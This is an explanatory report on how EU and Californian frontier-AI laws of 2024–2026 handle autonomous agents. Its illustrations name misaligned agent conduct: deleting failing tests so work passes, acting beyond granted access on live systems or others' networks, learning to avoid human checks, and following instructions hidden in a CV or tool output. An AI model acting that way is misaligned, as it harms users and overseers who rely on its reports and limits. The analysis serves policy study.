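# How the frontier AI laws and codes of 2024–2025 treated autonomous agents

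## What an AI agent is, and how a law can reach one

Between 2024 and 2025, the European Union and California adopted the first laws for the most capable general AI models, often called frontier models. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom began testing such models before release. Most people knew AI as a chatbot that answers questions, but software companies were bringing to market AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Some people argue that a period when AI works mainly as a tool gives governments time to prepare rules for agents. The laws, codes and testing agreements of 2024 and 2025 show how lawmakers, regulators and companies used that time.

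### Assistant and agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a file store, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A chat assistant answers a person's messages and affects the world only through what that person does with the answers.

Suppose a web shop charges some customers twice, and a programmer has to find out why. She pastes the payment code into an AI assistant's chat window and describes the fault. The assistant replies that the program repeats the charge whenever the bank is slow to respond, and suggests a check for an earlier payment. She reads the suggestion, adds the check, runs the tests and publishes the new version. The advice may be wrong and she may miss the mistake, but nothing happens to the shop until she acts.

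With an agent, she writes one sentence, "Some customers pay twice, please fix it", and gives it access to the code and a command line. The agent searches the files, writes a change and runs the tests. Two of them fail, so it revises the change and runs them again. If its permissions allow, it then puts the new version on the live site. It could also delete a test that keeps failing, or try its fix on the real payment system, and she might not find out about either until afterwards.

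*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, lists five features that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Products range from requiring confirmation before every action to requiring none at all.

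The model produces text in both an assistant and an agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) described the mechanism when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first offered it to developers. A developer sends the model a description of one or more functions, the model returns structured text that names a function to call, and the developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a call to a function named send_email. Repeating this exchange a few hundred times produces an agent. A person can also approve steps along the way, and OpenAI advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before the software sends an email, posts online or buys something. The difference between an assistant and an agent is therefore a matter of degree, and adding or removing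 a single confirmation button can change which one a product is.

People also use the word loosely. Willison (2025), who called the term "notoriously vague", recorded the definition that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave in January 2025: "AI systems that can do work for you independently." A Q&A page from the European Commission, the EU's executive, titled *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, requires only that an agent be able to take in input from its environment and act on it, for instance by issuing function calls. A chatbot that looks up the weather would qualify. Agents in the narrower sense, where the model takes many steps and nobody checks most of them, raise the harder legal problems.

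### What changes for a rule

A person must act on an assistant's output before it has an effect, so a rule can concentrate on misuse and release. To prevent someone from getting help with a weapon or a break-in and then carrying it out, the rule can make the developer test the model for dangerous knowledge and train it to refuse. The launch date is a sensible deadline for tests and paperwork because outsiders can't query the model before its release. Such a rule still leaves gaps, since assistants can mislead their users and thieves can steal an unreleased model. But the main way an assistant could contribute to large-scale harm is by helping a person who intends it.

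An agent can do harm that nobody intends. The programmer with the double charges wanted a working shop. If the agent tests its fix on real customers' cards, a rule against misuse would not apply, because nobody misused the agent. Outsiders can also steer an agent without being its user. In 2023, OpenAI warned of a demonstration in which a tool returned untrusted text containing instructions for the model to take actions the user had not asked for.

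The release date also matters less, because developers give models tools during training and testing, and use them inside the company, before any customer has access. If the test machine is connected to the internet, the model can reach other people's computers. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duties that start at release would not yet apply to such an incident.

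### Products and laws side by side

The assistant and agent periods overlapped. OpenAI had already tried plugins for ChatGPT when it released function calling in June 2023, six months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a model that could look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent that used its own web browser. Start-ups such as Replit already had coding agents in 2024, and the large model developers released their own in 2025.

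According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the AI Act's duties for such models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine providers took effect a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Date | Agent products | Laws and official texts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI offers function calling to developers | EU institutions are still negotiating the AI Act |
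| December 2023 | | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic offers computer use as a public beta | US and UK institutes have tested the same model before release |
| January 2025 | OpenAI launches Operator, a browser agent | |
| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, a coding agent | |
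| May 2025 | OpenAI previews Codex, a coding agent | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI builds Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode" | The EU Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines appear |
| August 2025 | | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| August 2026 | | The Commission gains the power to fine model providers |

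The early agents worked badly. Anthropic described computer use as "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and its model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. Yet in the same announcement Anthropic named six companies that were already trying it on tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps. Lawmakers in 2024 therefore had only weak agents to consider, alongside assistants that millions of people used every day. By July 2025 ChatGPT combined the two, and subscribers could switch from assistant to agent in a menu.

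### Model and system

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model is an essential part of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In the web shop example, the trained network is the model, and the coding product around it, with its command line, permissions and chat window, is the system.

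The distinction between model and system determines which duties each company has. One company may train the model, a second may build the coding agent, and the web shop may run it. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, with one set of duties for the model's provider and another for the system's. A company that makes both has both sets of duties.

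A company that builds an agent by adding tools to someone else's model will usually remain a system provider, even if the tools let the model do much more. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a model provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Connecting a finished model to a browser and a command line requires no training, so it would not meet this test.

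Agents fit this division awkwardly because their conduct depends on both the model and the system built around it. The coding agent's tendency to delete a failing test comes largely from the model's training, while its access to the live payment system depends on the permissions that the agent's builder and user grant. Neither a test of the model alone nor an inspection of the product's settings covers both. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, notes that terms from earlier generations of AI fit large language models poorly. The European Commission says only that an agent "typically" contains a GPAI model and constitutes an AI system, and that the rules for both apply.

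California has no matching pair of terms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" and imposes duties on the companies that train the largest models.

### Training compute

Both jurisdictions identify the most capable models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one calculation with decimal numbers. EU law presumes that a GPAI model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places it in the top tier, GPAI models with systemic risk. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

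For many language models the European Commission offers a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and far below the Californian one of 10^26. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to pass the Californian threshold.

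Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 25,000 of these chips would take about three months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The count includes more than the first long training run. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and the Commission's rule covers all computation that changes the model's parameters. This matters for agents because developers use such training to teach tool use. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator as the product of reinforcement learning, trained to use the buttons and menus that people see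 on a screen. The Commission excludes computation used for testing. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, so a small model can gain some of the parent's skill without the parent's training being added to its count.

A compute threshold is practical because a developer knows the figure in advance. EU law requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. But training compute doesn't reflect how a model is used. A model has the same count whether it runs as a chat assistant or as an agent with a company's passwords, and the computation an agent uses while it works isn't counted. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability. It can also place a model in the top tier by decision, and may then take autonomy and tool use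 into account. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The EU threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

### Five questions

Whether a law, code or testing agreement reaches agents depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does it cover a model acting through tools? A text can do so without the word "agent", if its definitions still apply once someone has connected the model to a browser or a command line.

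2. Does it name harm from the model's own conduct? Rules on weapons advice or criminal users leave out the agent that breaks into a computer on the way to an innocent goal.

3. Do its duties begin before release? The answer turns partly on what counts as release. The EU's term is "placing on the market", the first supply of a model on the Union market, and the Commission extends it to some internal processes that are essential to a service for others. SB 53 uses "deploy", which excludes handing a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation.

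4. Does it require testing with tools? Results depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's model of October 2024 rose from 14.9% to 22.0% on OSWorld when the testers merely allowed it more steps, and a written exam would have revealed little about either figure.

5. Does it require monitoring, stopping and reporting while the model runs? An agent can take hundreds of steps between one human look and the next. Someone has to notice when it goes wrong, be able to halt it, and tell the authorities, and a text may impose any one of these duties without the other two.

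## The EU AI Act of 2024: autonomy in the definitions, no mention of agents

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. EU law already required manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices to state what a product was for and check it against legal requirements before selling it. The proposal extended this method to AI systems and sorted them by use, so software for ranking job applicants would face strict requirements and a spam filter hardly any. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

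The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, the day after OpenAI offered function calling to developers. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology on europeansources.info, and the two institutions formally approved it in the spring of 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a chapter on GPAI models. The Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose and models by their capabilities.

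### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) closely fits an agent. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definition as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. The system has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

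Nannini and colleagues apply each of these phrases to agents. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that ask for confirmation before each action and agents that never ask. Adaptiveness covers an agent that stores memories and adjusts to feedback. The phrase about environments covers sending emails, changing files and making payments.

But a chat assistant also meets the definition in Article 3(1), as does a spam filter that has learned from examples. The article doesn't rank levels of autonomy or attach extra duties to higher ones. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and call for assessing each system's characteristics. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

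Nannini and colleagues think the Act omits the word "agent" deliberately, because a law that names particular software designs needs rewriting whenever the designs change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, has since added the term to the Act, in an annex that lists codes. The independent bodies that inspect some high-risk products use these codes to show which technologies they are competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that no other code includes, "including Agentic AI". The annex doesn't define the phrase, and no duty for the makers of agents depends on it.

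### Autonomy and tools in the rules for models

Under Article 51, the European Commission can place a model in the top tier even if it falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. When deciding, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the number of end-users and the model's reach. The Commission presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

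Point (e) of the annex, which concerns benchmarks and evaluations, includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, designation requires an overall assessment of the criteria. In its answers on agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

This route could matter for a small model that has learned from a much larger one and can work competently as an agent for hours. But point (e) is hard to apply, because tools are part of the system around a model. The same model may have no tools in one product and access to a company's command line in another, and its developer may not know what customers have connected. The Commission would have to decide which set-up to judge. Designation also only brings the model into the top tier, where a highly autonomous model has the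 same statutory duties as any other.

Recital 110 describes agents more directly than any of the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. The recital also lists dangers identified in international discussions, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where a model does something other than what people want. Other dangers are models that copy themselves or train other models, and tool use that could let a model control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also includes more familiar fears about people using models to develop weapons or attack computers. The EU recognised harm from a model's own conduct in June 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a model that could operate a computer screen.

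A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The binding definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is narrower. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the model. The risk of an agent deleting one company's files would probably not qualify, but a tendency to delete files in every product built on the same model might.

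The provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk has four main duties, which appear on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development, release and use;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
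- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties mentions autonomy or requires testers to connect the model to a browser or command line. A provider has to work out from the phrase "state of the art" whether such a test is necessary, or follow the much more detailed Code of Practice of 2025. The cybersecurity duty concerns attacks on the model, so the provider has to address the risk that the model will attack someone else's computers under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

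The Act is less clear about models that a company has not yet released. Article 55 expressly includes risks from development, but Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's general guide to the Act also describes pre-release research and development as exempt. A company that sells a model must therefore consider what could have gone wrong while building it, but a company that never releases its model may never have these duties. The definition is broader for AI systems, because a company "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. A firm that builds an agent only for its staff can therefore still be a provider.

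### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 makes the strength of safeguards for high-risk AI systems depend partly on autonomy. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems are either safety-related products or systems intended for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

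The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

Much of this list suits software that recommends something and waits for an answer. An employer can ignore a poor ranking of job applicants but can't unsend a rejection letter. Stopping an agent halfway through 200 letters also leaves some applicants with an answer and others without one, so a safe state requires a record of what the agent has already done. Requiring approval before each letter would avoid the problem, but someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour will soon stop reading them. Article 14 leaves such design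 choices open, and an agent's builder could satisfy it by holding all the letters in a queue until a person has checked the whole batch.

Most agents on the market fall outside Article 14. In their catalogue of common agents, Nannini and colleagues class recruitment agents as high-risk, and customer service and accounting agents as high-risk only if they feed into decisions such as who gets credit. They don't list coding agents as high-risk, although these can run whatever code they write. The Act may thus require no oversight of an agent with access to a company's servers, though it requires oversight of a much simpler program that ranks CVs.

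### A general office agent

Suppose a ten-person software firm builds an office agent on a large AI lab's model. The agent reads and sends email, edits calendars and opens files in a shared folder. A haulage company buys it to help with correspondence and meetings.

The laboratory is the provider of the GPAI model. According to the European Commission, it must keep technical documentation, give some of that information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model is in the top tier, the laboratory also has the four duties of Article 55. These duties are the same whether a customer builds an office agent or a cooking app.

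The software firm is the provider of the AI system but not of the model, because it connected tools to a finished model without retraining it. Article 5 forbids it to sell a system that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Article 50 requires it to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and that software can recognise the agent's text as AI-generated. Neither article requires a risk assessment or a stop button.

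The haulage company is the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Like the software firm, it must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. It has few other duties under the Act when it uses the system for ordinary office work.

In spring the company receives 200 applications for driving jobs, and the office manager tells the agent to read and rank them and invite the best ten applicants. The agent has the same model, tools and permissions as before, but its new task, analysing and filtering job applications, is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III.

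The legal consequences depend on the agent's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the software firm promises on its website to "sort your applicants", it is selling a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will need a risk-management process, suitable data, activity logs, human oversight and protection against attack. It must also check that the system meets the requirements before selling it, register it in an EU database, and respond to problems afterwards.

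Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk takes over as its provider. If the firm sold the agent only for correspondence and meetings, the haulage company would therefore have to do everything in the previous list for a product it didn't write and can't inspect.

The European Parliament and Council revised this part of the Act in 2026. The original provider must now supply documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, so the haulage company could get no help if the terms of sale ruled out such a change.

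A laboratory that supplies the model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. Makers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a GPAI model. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching these duties to cooperate.

The Act does not make clear whether the manager's one sentence changes the agent's "intended purpose". It might count only as misuse, which Article 3(13) defines as a use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour. A provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse, but misuse alone doesn't make an ordinary system high-risk. On that reading, no company would have the high-risk provider's duties, even though an agent had decided who would get an interview. This gap is small with conventional software, because a company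 has to buy or configure a program to rank applicants, whereas a general agent can do it when given an instruction.

If the agent counts as high-risk, the haulage company also has duties as its deployer. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the agent and assign oversight to someone with the necessary skills. It must also tell applicants that the agent helps decide about them and, if a decision legally affects an applicant, explain it on request.

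The arrangement is simpler if the laboratory sells its own office agent, because it then provides both the model and the system. The AI Office supervises most cases where one company provides both, while national authorities supervise the small firm's agent.

### Disagreement about whether the rules fit

The European Commission takes the preliminary view that the Act's definitions of AI system and GPAI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It says the AI Office will consider new strategies if agents require them. The office has also invited bids for technical help evaluating agents' safety and security. The law firm Steptoe likewise considers agents subject to "extensive regulation" under existing EU law. It advises companies to define an agent's purpose early, because a vague description can lead them to underestimate their duties or restrict the product needlessly.

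Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act covers agents, but they find that some agents can't comply with it. They identify difficulties with cybersecurity, oversight, transparency and changes in behaviour over time.

The cybersecurity problem concerns permissions. If a line in the office agent's instructions is all that keeps it out of the payroll folder, an applicant could hide a contrary instruction in a CV, and the model might follow it. Nannini and colleagues therefore want the limits enforced outside the model, by ordinary software that blocks the folder whatever text the model produces.

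Oversight is difficult because developers train agents by reinforcement learning. A human check can delay or prevent the reward, so a model may learn to avoid the check. A stop button doesn't help if the overseer never sees the action that should be stopped.

Transparency becomes harder when several companies' products work together. The office agent might ask a recruitment platform's agent for more information about an applicant, and that agent might pass the request to a third agent. The applicant may then deal with several systems without knowing which company operates each one.

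Changes in an agent's behaviour create the most serious legal problem. An agent with a memory may learn which applicants the manager prefers and, after six months, rank them differently from the version the provider assessed. Article 3(23) defines a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If nobody can trace how the agent's behaviour has changed, the provider can't tell whether a new assessment is required. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

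Technical standards could help by turning the Act's general wording into tests engineers can run. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline and later aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues expect the drafts to address several of these problems, and the cybersecurity draft already identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. But they cite a less hopeful forecast from The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

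The philosopher Federico Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, goes further, arguing that better standards can't repair the Act's basic method. He says product-safety assessment requires a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. A coffee machine meets all three conditions. A general agent's purpose is to do whatever its user wants. An assessor learns nothing from a purpose as broad as "helping users", and a narrow one would misdescribe the product. The agent can also combine actions in ways that no developer predicted, and its actions change the circumstances that determine how likely harm is.

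Faroldi accepts that the rules for GPAI models don't depend on an intended purpose, but he thinks they have a similar weakness. They require the provider to foresee harmful effects, and the usual safeguards filter a model's inputs and outputs. With an agent, each step may look harmless even though the sequence causes harm. Opening an applicant's CV, searching for her name online and writing a note to the manager are all normal office tasks. Together they could produce a file on her health or politics that no filter would have stopped.

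For agents in restricted settings, Faroldi proposes measuring how often they break stated constraints. A tester could forbid the office agent to open the payroll folder or send a rejection without approval, run it through many trial tasks, and add up the violations, weighting each by its probability. He admits that this doesn't work for truly general agents, because nobody knows what range of situations they will meet. For those he suggests designing agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action. This second proposal assumes a lot. Faroldi says that sufficiently general agents respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", but nobody has shown how to build an agent that reliably does so, and he notes that good behaviour can't prove that an agent has accepted a rule.

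His objection to intended purpose is stronger, as the 200 applications illustrate, but it affects some agents more than others. The office agent has access to email, calendars and one folder, so its maker can list everything it can access, though nobody can list every order in which it might act. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting compliance with such an inventory, covering actions, data, connected systems and affected people. The inventory is much less useful once the agent has a web browser or a command line, which can reach almost anything. Faroldi also overstates how much the rules for models focus on the period before deployment, since Article 55 covers risks from use and requires providers to report serious incidents.

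### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. Standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready, and the European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the rules. Article 14 kept its wording but moved to the new dates with the rest.

| Applies from | Rules | Relevance to agents |
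|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; AI literacy | No AI system may harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models | Developers of top-tier models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency under Article 50 | People must know when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the grace period for marking AI-generated content | Agents already on the market before August 2026 must comply too |
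| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Recruitment agents need risk management, logs and human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Agents in products such as medical devices may need the same safeguards |

The Omnibus also loosened the literacy rule, so that companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

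As of December 2026, the rules in force fall more heavily on the laboratory that develops a model than on the companies that build and use agents. The laboratory must assess what its most capable model might do in other people's products. A software firm that builds an agent must disclose that it is an AI system and avoid the practices the AI Act prohibits, but the Act doesn't yet require the firm to provide human oversight, even if it sells the agent for recruitment.

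Some recruitment agents may remain exempt after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A provider could put an agent on sale in November 2027 and keep selling copies of it under the exemption. This suits products that don't change after sale better than agents updated every few weeks. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. An agent's behaviour can also change through memory while its design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

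If the haulage company's agent rejects a driver before the high-risk rules apply, he has to rely on other laws. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. But it might not help him if the office manager read and approved the agent's ranking.

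## California's SB 1047 and its veto in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in California's legislature on 7 February 2024, while the EU institutions were completing the AI Act. The bill had a much narrower aim than the AI Act. It dealt only with catastrophes, and most of its duties fell on the few companies able to train the most expensive models. The state Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly, the lower house, on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so none of it became law.

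### Covered models and the tools added to them

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar threshold only for inflation. No model then on the market was known to exceed the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the bill's June hearing, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it.

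The bill still covered a model after someone gave it tools. Its definition of a "post-training modification" included giving a model "access to tools or data", and a "covered model derivative" included a copy modified in this way or combined with other software. A coding agent built on a covered model was therefore a derivative. The bill required the company that trained the model to consider the risks from such derivatives, even when another company built the agent. The agent's builder would have had a developer's duties only if it retrained the model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the builder becomes the provider of an AI system.

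A small amount of retraining can change how a model behaves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that may be unreliable. The final bill handled such retraining badly. Read literally, it treated a copy retrained for less than $10 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative. The copy became a derivative again if someone combined it with other software, as the builder of an agent does.

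### Critical harm

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm" that a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled". The definition included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
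- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, if it acted with limited human oversight and a person doing the same would have committed a crime;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047's clause on a model's own conduct described harm by an agent more directly than any article of the EU AI Act. It applied only if the model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and its conduct resulted in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. The conduct also had to be something that, if done by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime.

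Comparing the model with a person avoided the question of whether software can have a guilty mind, but the final text did not specify what mental state that person should be imagined to have. For example, an agent might take money from millions of bank accounts while trying to correct an error. A person who did this deliberately would be a thief, but one who made an honest mistake might not be. The June 2024 version would have settled the matter by assuming a person with the mental state that the crime required.

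The damage threshold was also very high, at $500 million. An agent that wiped a small firm's files would fall far short of it. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wanted to remove the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime because developers would struggle to estimate such damage in early tests. The bill's main duties depended on the risk of damage, however, so they applied even if none had occurred.

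### Duties from training to use

Before training began, SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. If a customer's agent called a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could have cut it off. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the computers on which a customer trained or ran such models, so a second company could often have stopped a model too.

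The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, state the conditions for a shutdown, and explain how the tests assessed risks from post-training modifications. A developer that tested its model only as a chat assistant would therefore have had to account for what might happen once someone gave the model a browser or a command line.

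Before using the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, take reasonable care to install safeguards, and try to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. Tracing matters more for an agent, which may change files and send messages without leaving any sign of who did so. The developer could not use or release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

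From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

For a first violation, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, those penalties would have been at most $15 million and $45 million. They would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener added this limit to address concerns about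 premature enforcement, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

### Behaviour that no user requested

The first reportable incident on the bill's list was a covered model or derivative "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The bill also listed the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use to cause critical harm. An incident was reportable only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

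This additional condition kept the clause from covering almost everything an agent does. A user who asks an agent to repair a payment system does not request each search, edit and test along the way, so without the condition the developer might have had to report every unexpected step. Under the condition, the developer would not have had to report an agent that deleted a failing test, but probably would have had to report one that broke into a power company's network to find a missing file.

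The word "request" would still have caused disputes. An agent might, for example, break into a network to complete a legitimate task for its user. The text is more naturally read as covering that conduct, since the user requested the result and not the break-in, but a developer could have argued the opposite. The case is clearer when an agent follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page, because the outsider is not the user.

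SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or of facts that pointed to one. The bill required a yearly review of safeguards but no continuous monitoring of what a model did, so a company that kept few records of its agents' actions might not have discovered an incident for months.

### Training and "reasonable evaluation"

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model before releasing it or using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. A company that wanted a new model to write the company's software would have had to assess it first, even if no customer had access to it. The duty to install safeguards and the ban on dangerous models also covered such internal use. Under an earlier version of the bill, amended on 16 April, a developer without an exemption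 had to test its model once training was complete, but the safeguards and the ban applied only before "commercial, public, or widespread use".

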